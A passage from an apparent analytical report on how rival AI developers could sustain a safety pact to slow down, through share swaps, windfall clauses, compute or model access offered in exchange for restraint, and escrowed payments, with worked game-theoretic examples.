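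Owning part of a rival can also weaken the threat that holds a pact together. David Malueg found in 1992 that it can make collusion harder to sustain, because an owner that punishes the rival shares the rival's losses. The same problem could arise in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm keeps pacing because it expects the other to race if it leaves the pact. A firm that owns a quarter of the leaver bears a quarter of any loss it causes the leaver by racing in return.

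Companies that currently own stakes in rival AI developers still compete with them. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Microsoft introduced MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model it had trained entirely in-house, while it owned part of OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). These companies might have competed harder without their stakes, but the stakes did not stop them from building rival models.

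Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have other dealings with the developers that encourage growth. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power.

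These commitments make a slowdown expensive if it reduces Anthropic's sales, since the bills stay the same. Anthropic could use some of the computing power to serve more customers with existing models if there were enough demand. For these investments to support a safety pact, the companies would have to replace the revenue targets with conditions on safety or pace, and let Anthropic postpone its purchases during an agreed slowdown.

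### The size of a swap

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a quarter of it would be worth $375 billion, more than four times the $81.3 billion it raised from the public. The $1.5 trillion probably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. Amazon's 14.6% was worth $161 billion, so the existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion and a quarter of them about $276 billion. A swap would therefore have to specify which shares it counts, since employees' options and Amazon's notes can both dilute a rival's stake later.

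Exchanging shares takes much less cash than buying them, because each side receives the other's shares in return for its own. Existing owners lose mainly through any difference in value between the shares exchanged, limits on selling them, and taxes. Competition law may also forbid stakes this large between close rivals.

Equal percentages of two companies are rarely worth the same amount. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News. At that valuation, which may be out of date, a quarter of OpenAI is worth $213 billion, while a quarter of Anthropic is worth $375 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation. If the two companies' owners exchanged quarters, Anthropic's owners would give up $162 billion more than they received. OpenAI's side could pay the difference in cash, which would take about twice what Anthropic raised in its public offering, or exchange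 44% of OpenAI for 25% of Anthropic.

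## Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a developer's advance pledge to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. Signing one costs almost nothing while such profits still look unlikely, whereas exchanging large blocks of shares would be expensive today. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed the idea to spread the gains from AI and help people who lose their jobs to it. Because the clause reduces what a developer can win by racing, it might also reduce the gain from leaving a safety pact, though it was not designed for that purpose.

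### What a developer promises

The payment depends on the developer's annual profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product (everything the world produces in a year). O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative schedule:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
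| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Suppose a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It gives away:

- nothing from the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

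The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than 10% of the profit.

Companies are a long way from paying such sums. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at an annual profit of about $120 billion, and the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, repeated for a whole year, would come to about $3.9 billion, and would have to grow about thirtyfold before the company owed anything.

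The clause is a binding contract between the developer and the distributors, the bodies that would receive and spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it is lawful in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. Stock options are similar, since they can be worth little when a company grants them and billions later. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to challenge the clause.

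### Why signing early is cheap

To estimate the cost of signing a windfall clause in 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance that the company will owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discount at 10% a year by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, and get an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a leading technology company.

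In return, the company might find it easier to recruit staff, win customers and avoid hostile regulation. It would enjoy these benefits from the day it signed, long before it had to pay.

The expected cost of the promise rises quickly as the windfall gets closer. If the chance of a windfall were 10% and payments started in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. The legal defence would also be weaker, because it relies on the low expected cost at the time of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want companies to sign before any of them has a clear prospect of a windfall.

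### Who receives the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to distribute the money: a fund whose expert managers make grants, a trust that benefits every living person equally, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals. All three would benefit the public. A clause meant to support a safety pact could instead pay the developers that lose the race, or only the members that kept to the pact.

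The three-developer example shows the difference, though its numbers are again only illustrative. Suppose the payoffs are profits and L gives away half of anything it earns above 44, whether or not it stays in the pact. L gives away 3 if it stays and earns 50, and 6 if it leaves and earns 56.

| Who receives L's payment | L's payoff if it stays | L's payoff if it leaves | L's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
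| No clause | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| The public | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| M and F, whatever they do | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Members that kept to the pact, in equal shares | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| L itself if it kept to the pact, otherwise M and F | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Paying the public makes leaving less profitable for L, but it doesn't pay anyone to stay. L still gains by leaving unless the rate is 100%. At the 20% rate in the 2020 schedule, L would keep 4.8 of the original 6.

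Even so, a clause that pays the public can make a pact affordable. In the earlier case where L would get 66 by leaving, the pact was worth 2 less than the three outside options combined. With the clause, L would keep only 55 after leaving, so the outside options would total 111. The pact would be worth 117 after L's payment to the public, leaving a surplus of 6. M and F could then pay L to stay without any external funding.

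If L pays M and F regardless of what they do, it faces the same choice as if it paid the public. The payment also gives M and F no reason to stay in the pact, because they would collect the money even if they broke it. It does make losing less painful, which can calm a race driven by fear, as Tan's split of the prize with the runner-up would. Kapelko objects that such a clause needs an outside enforcer that can compel payment, and that no worldwide authority has that power.

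Money that goes only to members that kept to the pact is a true side payment, because a developer loses it by leaving. With equal shares, M and F each receive 1 for staying, but L gets back only 1 of the 3 it paid, and the rate would have to be 75% to remove its gain from leaving. If L instead gets its whole payment back for staying, a rate of 50% is enough for it to break even. L's payment then works like a deposit that it forfeits to M and F if it leaves.

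### A windfall clause in the AI race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a clause to the Armstrong race, in which developers cut their safety levels to win. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Each developer has a donation enmity, d, which measures how bad it considers such a donation compared with a disaster. If d is 0, it values the donation as much as keeping the money, and if d is 1, it considers the donation no better than a disaster. With enmity e towards rivals and a winner's safety level of s,

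winner's payoff = s(1 − τd)

loser's payoff = s[(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)]

The difference between winning and losing is s(1 − τ)e. A larger pledge narrows this difference, because the winner and the loser value the donation equally. If the winner pledges the whole prize, the difference disappears and every developer chooses full safety.

The main case has two developers, a maximum capability µ of 2, and an e of 0.5. The developers will know each other's capabilities during the race, but not when they decide whether to sign. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23% and each developer expects a payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, there is no disaster and each gets 1 − d, so they do better by signing if d is below about 0.42.

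Developers will accept a higher donation enmity when the race is more dangerous. The table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to the main case and three riskier ones.

| Developers | Enmity, e | Maximum capability, µ | Chance of disaster without a clause | Highest d at which they would pledge everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 42% | 0.71 |
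| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.75 |

A dangerous race is worth little to the developers, so they give up less by signing a windfall clause and gain more from the added safety. With five developers, they would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than they disliked a rival's victory.

These results assume that the clause takes effect only if everybody signs. Internal stability is a harder test, since one developer could stay out while the other remained bound. Suppose d is 0.4 in the main case, so that each developer gets 0.60 with the clause. Solving the race in the same way gives about 0.70 to a developer that stays out and 0.47 to the one still bound, so a developer does better by staying out. But the bound developer would get 0.58 if the clause lapsed, so its threat to let the clause lapse is credible, unlike M and F's threat to abandon their pact if L left.

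A developer might also sign early and try to withdraw once it learns it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would rarely happen, because knowing each other's capabilities often makes developers more willing to accept a clause. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause, and d is 0.4. Under its ideal clause, it would pledge 62.5% of the prize, which would bring full safety and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. If it had already pledged everything, its payoff would be 0.6, so it would want to renegotiate but would still prefer the old clause to none.

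"Rarely" seems too strong for a developer that has pledged the whole prize, though. A leader with a large lead would be careful anyway, so the clause costs it money and adds little safety. In the main case with d at 0.4, the leader would do better without the clause whenever its capability lead is more than 0.3, as it is in 72% of races. Withdrawing in these cases would do limited harm because they are the safest races. If the leader could withdraw as soon as it learned the capabilities, the chance of disaster would be about 3%, still far below the 23% without a clause.

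### Would it stabilise a pact?

The argument for using a windfall clause to stabilise a safety pact has four premises:

1. Members are tempted to leave mainly by the profit from winning the race.
2. That profit would be high enough for the clause to apply.
3. The clause would take enough of it to change a member's decision.
4. A member deciding whether to leave would expect to pay.

The first two premises fit a race for one enormous prize better than they fit today's market. A developer that leaves a pact to win customers next year would probably earn profits far below 0.1% of world output, and would keep everything it gained. A pact could set a much lower threshold, but signing would then cost more. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may never apply, and suggest refining the schedule or using the company's stock market value instead of its profit. Investors respond to expected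 profits, so payments based on market value could start earlier, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

The third premise conflicts with the claim that signing is cheap. A pledge with an expected cost of $649 million can't outweigh a gain of billions from leaving. The expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so the clause has the most force late in the race, when the temptation to leave may also be greatest. This helps only if members can't withdraw before then.

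A developer might also avoid the payment by assigning its profits to a subsidiary, selling its AI to a company that never signed, or paying the profits out as dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause can cover the whole corporate group, that the sale price would itself count as profit, and that a company must allow for its debts before paying dividends. Spending is harder to deal with, because they want signatories to be able to reinvest and leave the accounting rules for later. As with profit sharing, a developer that spends all its revenue on racing would owe nothing.

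A clause that pays the public can still work even though disaster could come before any payment, because it changes what developers expect to gain. In Bova and colleagues' model, developers take more precautions beforehand because winning is worth less to them. A long wait doesn't change this much, since a developer that discounts a distant payment also discounts the distant prize. The delay is a bigger problem when the clause is supposed to pay members for their restraint. A member that loses revenue during a slowdown in 2027 can't pay its staff with a claim on profits in 2040, unless a bank will lend against that claim.

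The fourth premise is the weakest. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the winner would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might defeat lawsuits or bribe and threaten judges. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might work against a very rich company that still obeys the law, but they would do little against one powerful enough to ignore it. If developers expect the winner to break its word, the clause gives them no reason to slow down.

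A windfall clause could favour developers that haven't signed it, because they can offer investors a larger share of any windfall. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories issue new shares whose holders would be paid from windfall profits before the clause's recipients. A tax at the same rates would avoid the problem within one country, since every developer there would owe it, but it would not apply to foreign developers.

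### Pledges in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI used to have something similar to a windfall clause. From 2019, it capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

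All shareholders now own ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth more than $5 trillion.

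The change greatly reduced what the nonprofit would receive from an extreme windfall. It would have received every dollar of an investor's return above the cap, but now has a claim to about 26 cents of each dollar of profit, plus whatever the warrant brings. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

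For a safety pact, the Foundation's stake works like a 26% clause with no threshold. If L had such an owner, its other shareholders would still keep 74% of the gain from leaving, or 4.44 out of 6. Unlike the recipients of a windfall clause, the Foundation also appoints the company's directors, so it could make OpenAI stay in a pact. But the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's growth. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, November 2026) gives a valuation at which an undiluted 26% would be worth $325 billion.

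Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. The company may raise the percentage as it grows. At its IPO price, 5% was worth roughly $55 billion to $75 billion, depending on which shares are counted. Because the commitment is a flat share with no threshold, the other shareholders would keep 95% of any gain from leaving a pact.

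Other plans are less definite. Musk has pledged SpaceX shares to children across America, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price Promise* (2026). *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Trump hinted in July at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details. None of these plans pays a rival developer or depends on whether a company keeps to a safety pact.

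The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has stayed closer to the 2020 proposal. It has been designing a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share. Companies would pay into it once their profits passed a threshold such as 1% of world output.

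## Compute and model access in exchange for restraint

A developer can give a rival computing power (compute) or access to its best model. Compute can arrive within weeks, whereas a windfall clause might pay nothing for decades. Compute and model access are both provided continuously, so the developer can measure what the rival uses and cut off the supply if the rival leaves the pact. But these payments in kind can also increase the capability that the pact limits.

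A payment in kind can be worth more to the receiver than to the giver. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres, partly because the chips did not match. Anthropic was short of compute. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, according to *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026). The chips were therefore probably worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

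A difference like this can remove a pact's need for external funding. When L's outside option was 66, L needed 16 to stay, and M and F could give up only 14 between them. That 14 would be enough if they gave it as compute worth at least a seventh more to L than to them.

However, L may keep part of the benefit after it leaves. Suppose its outside option is again 56, so it needs only 6 to stay, but it could leave and keep half the value of any compute it receives, perhaps as a better model. The compute then raises L's outside option by half the compute's value, so L needs compute worth 12. If L could keep the full value, no amount would be enough.

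### What a developer could offer

Developers use compute to train new models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. The table compares training and inference compute with two other things a developer could offer.

| Payment | Can the giver cut it off? | When is it worth more than it costs? | Does it raise capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity | Yes | When the receiver is turning customers away | Indirectly |
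| Training compute | Yes, but the receiver keeps what it has trained | When the giver has chips it cannot use well | Yes |
| Access to a finished model | Yes, unless the giver hands over the weights | When the receiver's own model is much weaker | Yes, for a weaker developer |
| Safety tools | Only future updates | Almost always, since copying costs little | Sometimes |

Borrowed inference capacity can still help L train models, although it looks like the safest form of compute to offer. If L serves its customers on M's chips, it can use its own chips for training. It could also use the borrowed chips to run AI agents that help build its next model. A pact would therefore have to limit L's total training and research, because limiting only the borrowed chips would achieve little.

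L already has the best model, so it has no use for access to M's or F's. But L could offer access to its own model if M or F were tempted to leave the pact. A follower that can sell the leader's model has less need to train its own, although it could also use the outputs to train one by distillation.

Safety tools make a poor side payment because the threat to withhold them is weak. If L left the pact and M stopped sharing a tool that makes L's models safer, M would also face a higher risk of disaster. Developers also have reason to share such tools without a pact. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together on safety in September 2026, although none of them had agreed to slow down in return.

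### Rewards and sanctions between racing teams

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) is an early attempt to model payments in kind between AI developers. Pairs of teams race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams skip them and move at a higher speed, s. An unsafe team that wins may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

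If s is 1.5, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster as follows:

- Below 33%, the teams do better on average if they all skip precautions, and they do skip them.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe teams spread anyway.
- Above 78%, safe teams spread without any incentives.

Han and colleagues then let safe teams change their rivals' speed. A safe team can reward a safe rival by making it faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, or sanction an unsafe rival by making it slower. Either action also slows the team that takes it.

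A reward helps only if it speeds up the receiver by more than it slows the giver. If it adds 3 to the receiver's speed and slows the giver by 1.5, rewarding teams have an advantage over unsafe ones when the chance of disaster is above 44%, compared with 78% for ordinary safe teams. But rewarding teams remain rare, because safe teams that accept rewards without giving any do even better. Rewarding teams mainly displace unsafe teams, and ordinary safe teams then take over.

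Sanctions promote safety under a wider range of conditions than rewards do. A sanction that slows the sanctioning team as much as its rival can still favour safety, and one strong enough to stop both teams does so across the whole middle range of risk. Rewards work better in that range only when they slow the giver considerably but speed up the recipient far more. When the danger is low, strong sanctions can suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

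That advice is hard to apply to a pact to slow down. In the example, two teams that reward each other both move at a speed of 2.5, faster than the unsafe team's 1.5. The extra speed is harmless in the model because a safe team never causes a disaster, however fast it goes, but it would defeat the purpose of a pact whose members think speed itself is dangerous. Rewards of this kind fit better with a pact to spend more on safety.

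The model also counts a disaster as a loss only to the team that caused it. Its low-risk range therefore includes a 30% chance of disaster, which hardly anyone would accept if the disaster also hit rivals and the public.

### Charging for the added danger

Kapelko tries to deal with the extra speed by taxing it. An intermediary arranges for pairs of developers to share compute, data and technical discoveries. For each deal, it charges a fee equal to the extra damage expected from earlier deployment, and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

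If the two developers' AI is worth Vᵢ and Vⱼ, a deal multiplies the total by k, which is slightly above 1. The joint gain is (k − 1)(Vᵢ + Vⱼ), and the developers split both the gain and the fee equally. They use the intermediary if the fee is

- smaller than the cost of finding, negotiating and monitoring a deal by themselves, and
- smaller than the joint gain.

The fee is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/µ

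where λ is the speed of safety learning, τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, D is the damage from a disaster and µ is the growth rate of the AI's value. The last term is how much sooner deployment comes, adding the two developers' gains together. The first term is how much the chance of safe deployment falls for each unit of time lost.

Suppose two developers each have an AI worth 1,000, and a deal would raise the value of each by 1%, for a joint gain of 20. Arranging the deal directly would cost them 15 in total. Suppose also that safety learning runs at 0.1 a year, the developers would spend five years on safety, value grows by 50% a year and a disaster costs 5,000. The deal would bring deployment forward by about 15 days and make a disaster 0.24 percentage points more likely. The intermediary's fee equals the resulting increase in expected disaster costs, which is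 12.1. After the fee, each developer would gain 3.9 through the intermediary, compared with 2.5 from a direct deal.

If a disaster would cost 10,000, the fee doubles to 24.3, which is more than the deal is worth. The developers would then do better to deal directly and pay nothing for the danger they add. Making the deals more productive would not help, because raising k − 1 increases the gain and the fee in the same proportion. With these numbers, two equally valuable developers will pay the fee only if a disaster costs less than about eight times the value of one developer's AI. Kapelko expects large developers to meet the conditions easily, but the cost of a worldwide catastrophe would probably exceed that limit.

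Developers might also use the intermediary once and then go round it. Kapelko's answer is to exclude any that do. A developer stays honest if

f/2 < m × [(k − 1)V − f/2] × γ/(1 − γ)

where f is the fee, m is the number of deals it expects each year, V is the average value of the two developers' AI and γ is what a payment of 1 next year is worth today. The left side is the half of the fee that it saves by cheating once, and the right side is the value of the future deals it would lose. In the first illustration, with one deal a year and γ at 0.9, cheating saves 6.1 and costs 35.4. If γ falls below about 0.61, cheating pays. A developer that expects the race to end within a year or two might well value future deals that little.

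The condition also assumes that exclusion ends all cooperation, but two developers that have worked together know how to do it again. If that experience cut the cost of a direct deal from 15 to 8, each would get 6 without the intermediary and 3.9 with it. Exclusion would then punish them only if every other developer also refused to deal with them. Kapelko hopes a small group would do this.

The scheme relies on direct dealing being costly, and Kapelko describes direct cooperation as rare. That assumption was already doubtful by June 2026, because Anthropic and SpaceX had reached a deal worth tens of billions of dollars without an intermediary collecting a fee for alignment research.

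### When the research speeds up the race

Kapelko proves that if the fees pay for research that improves only safety, the fund eventually closes Tan's suicide region, in which developers deploy at an expected loss. But it has to do so before the AI becomes valuable enough for them to rush. Some of the research could also make AI more capable, which would bring that moment closer.

Let ρ measure how far the funded work advances capabilities, from 0 for pure safety research to 1 for pure capability research. The fund can win only if ρ is below

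τΓα/(τΓα + L\*κ)

where Γ measures how far the AI's value still is from the point at which developers would rush, and L\* measures how much safety work remains. α is how much a dollar of pure safety research speeds up safety learning, and κ is how much a dollar of pure capability research speeds up the growth of the AI's value. If τΓα and L\*κ are equal, the cutoff is 50%. If safety money is then half as effective, it falls to 33%. In a race where the winner takes the whole prize, L\* is infinite and the cutoff is zero.

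Above the cutoff, more deals can't make the scheme work. The outlook is even less favourable in a stricter version of the calculation, in which safety builds up gradually. In that version, quadrupling the number of deals roughly halves the time that safety research needs but can cut the time available by up to three-quarters, so at any ρ above zero, too many deals eventually make the fund lose.

Kapelko therefore wants the intermediary to fund only projects with a low ρ, measured using a method that Ren and colleagues published in 2024 for checking whether safety tests mostly track general capability. But Kapelko concedes that there is no accepted way to apply this method to interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. That leaves a large part of the field hard to classify.

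The value of α is just as uncertain. Kapelko treats it as constant, so the thousandth dollar buys as much safety as the first, and does so immediately. But a fund that grew quickly might run out of good projects or qualified researchers, and the research could take years, whereas a deal speeds up development at once. Kapelko also argues that the fund would keep pace with the race because fees rise with the value of the developers' AI, but the fee formula doesn't contain that value. For a given k and µ, developers whose AI was ten times as valuable would pay the same fee.

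The scheme doesn't currently reward restraint, because the intermediary excludes developers for avoiding fees but not for racing. A pact could change that by limiting the scheme to its members. In the illustration, a developer that left the pact would then lose future deals worth 35.4, unless it could arrange them directly.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised help in kind to a competitor in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

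In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would therefore provide both the restraint and the help. The promise could still make the leading project more careful, because a leader that trusted it would have one fewer rival to fear and could spend more of its lead on precautions. The leader would also have to be safety-conscious to qualify, and most commercial deals between AI developers have no such condition. But the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and doesn't name anyone other than OpenAI to decide whether a project qualifies. OpenAI's help might also speed up the leader just when the pact required it to slow down.

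It is unclear whether the promise still holds, and a rival would be unwise to count on it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, it survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring along with the rest of the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. By then the company had also published a newer statement, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted "no one to have the ring". Helping a single project to finish first would be hard to reconcile with that view.

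### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX is a much larger transfer of compute between rivals. Under the terms in SpaceX's May filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies later enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites Anthropic's October filing, which shows that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until early 2027.

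At first the deal seemed to separate inference from training. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that SpaceX could not use Colossus 1 to train its Grok models, so Anthropic would use it for inference while SpaceX trained on the newer Colossus 2. But by June, Anthropic was also renting capacity at Colossus 2.

Renting out compute may have made SpaceX less eager to race. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money this way, and that Musk has warned it might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. Musk has also sidelined some internal projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine. SpaceX now forgoes rent on every chip it uses for its own models. But it remains free to use its chips that way, and the ones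 it rents out go to a developer closer to the frontier, so the deal could easily speed up AI development overall.

In posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Musk claimed that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm ...". The press release did not include this condition, and it is unclear whether the contract does (Fortune, 2026). Even if it does, the condition would apply only after Anthropic's AI had done harm, and would not limit how fast Anthropic develops new models. Willison assumes that Musk, who owns a rival developer, would decide what counts as harm.

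### The missing condition

Under an ordinary supply contract, a buyer gets the compute it pays for whether or not it exercises restraint. If Anthropic left a safety pact, SpaceX would still have to lease it the same chips at the same price, so the lease gives Anthropic no reason to stay in the pact.

The lease would be a side payment only if the contract made supply, or a favourable price, depend on Anthropic keeping to the pact. The condition would need to cover all of Anthropic's training and research, including work on other companies' chips. Someone other than SpaceX should decide whether Anthropic has met it, perhaps using reports from embedded evaluators.

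A threat by SpaceX to stop supply would be fairly credible. The company told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because frontier compute was scarce. Scarcity also makes the threat more effective, since Anthropic would struggle to replace the chips and could lose the customers it serves with them. A condition on supply could therefore work even if Anthropic paid the full market price.

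The 90-day notice period would weaken compute access as an incentive for restraint, because a developer could leave the pact and keep using the chips until the period ended. Ending access immediately could disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong. A discount would be easier to stop. If SpaceX took 20% off the full monthly price, Anthropic would save about $620 million a month, and the contract could end the discount on the day Anthropic left the pact. SpaceX would need its own reason to offer the discount, such as a lower risk of disaster or compensation from other members.

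One supplier's conditions might still not keep a developer in the pact. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure with six partners over a decade, largely under contracts that it cannot cancel. If only SpaceX required restraint, Anthropic could leave the pact and continue training on the other suppliers' chips.

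## Whether a promised payment will be made

In a conditional side payment, the payer promises money, shares or computing power, and the receiver promises to hold back. Either can break its promise after the other has kept its own. Calculations of which pacts are affordable assume that members pay what they agreed to pay. However, Finus notes in *Modesty Pays* that some environmental protocols provide for transfers but have a large backlog of payments.

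Two American developers could take a broken contract to court, if competition law allowed the payment. A court is much less help against a foreign developer, or against one that has just won the race. The payment is more likely to be made if both parties do better by keeping their promises, even when nobody can force them to.

### Payments that both parties will honour

Suppose the receiver holds back for a year and the payer then gives it x. They repeat this every year, and the pact ends if either breaks its promise. What they do depends on five numbers:

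- v is the receiver's yearly payoff inside the pact, before the payment.
- d is its payoff in the year it leaves.
- o is its payoff in each year after that.
- b is the payer's yearly gain from the pact, before it pays anything.
- δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both give to next year compared with this year.

A receiver that stays gets v + x every year. If it leaves, it gets d once and o from then on, which is worth the same as a steady (1 − δ)d + δo a year. It therefore stays if

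x ≥ (1 − δ)d + δo − v

By the time the payment is due, the receiver has already held back, so the payer could keep the money and lose nothing this year. But the receiver would then leave, and the payer would lose b − x in every later year. Those losses are worth δ(b − x)/(1 − δ) today. The payer pays if they are at least as large as x, which simplifies to

x ≤ δb

Suppose v is 6, o is 7, d is 20 and b is 10. If δ is 0.9, the receiver needs at least 2.3 and the payer will pay up to 9, so any payment from 2.3 to 9 is self-enforcing. If δ is 0.5, the receiver needs at least 7.5 and the payer will pay no more than 5, so no payment works. The pact is still worth having, because it gives the payer 10 a year and costs the receiver only 1 a year in the long run, but the parties can't trust each other enough to keep it going. δ has to be at least 0.61 for any payment to work.

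### A race that one period could decide

δ depends on how much the parties discount money and on how likely the deal is to still matter next year. An ordinary company might value next year's money at 90% or 95% of this year's, well above 0.61. But if both parties see a 40% chance that the race will be over by then, and they discount money by 5%, δ is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. This is below 0.61, so no payment works.

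Leaving is also more tempting when one year can decide the race, because d then includes the prize for winning. When δ is 0.9, the payments in the example stop working once d exceeds 87.

Paying more often can help. With quarterly payments, the same beliefs give a δ of 0.87 from one quarter to the next, and payments at a yearly rate of 2.7 to 8.7 would work. A receiver that leaves would profit for only three months before the pact ends. This assumes that the payer notices within three months, which it may not if the receiver hides its newest models, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

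### Escrow

The payer could instead pay at the start of each year. It would then pay up to the full b, because it gets the restraint only after paying. But the receiver could take the money and leave, so the minimum payment needed to keep it in the pact rises to the earlier minimum divided by δ. Paying in advance moves the risk from the receiver to the payer without making the pact possible at any lower δ.

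Escrow protects both sides better. The payer gives the money to a neutral third party at the start of the year, which releases it to the receiver at the end if the receiver has held back. The payer then can't default after the receiver has held back, and the receiver can't take the money without doing so.

| When the payer pays | Payments that work at δ = 0.9 | Payments that work at δ = 0.5 | Lowest δ at which any payment works |
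|---|---|---|---|
| After each year of restraint | 2.3 to 9 | None | 0.61 |
| Before each year of restraint | 2.6 to 10 | None | 0.61 |
| Into escrow before, released after | 2.3 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 | 0.31 |

Escrow protects only the money already in the account, and the payer can still refuse to fund the following year. The third party holding the money also has to decide whether the receiver has held back, and must be able to resist pressure from either side. For a payment between an American and a Chinese developer, the third party would probably have to be somewhere that neither government controls.

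### Deposits

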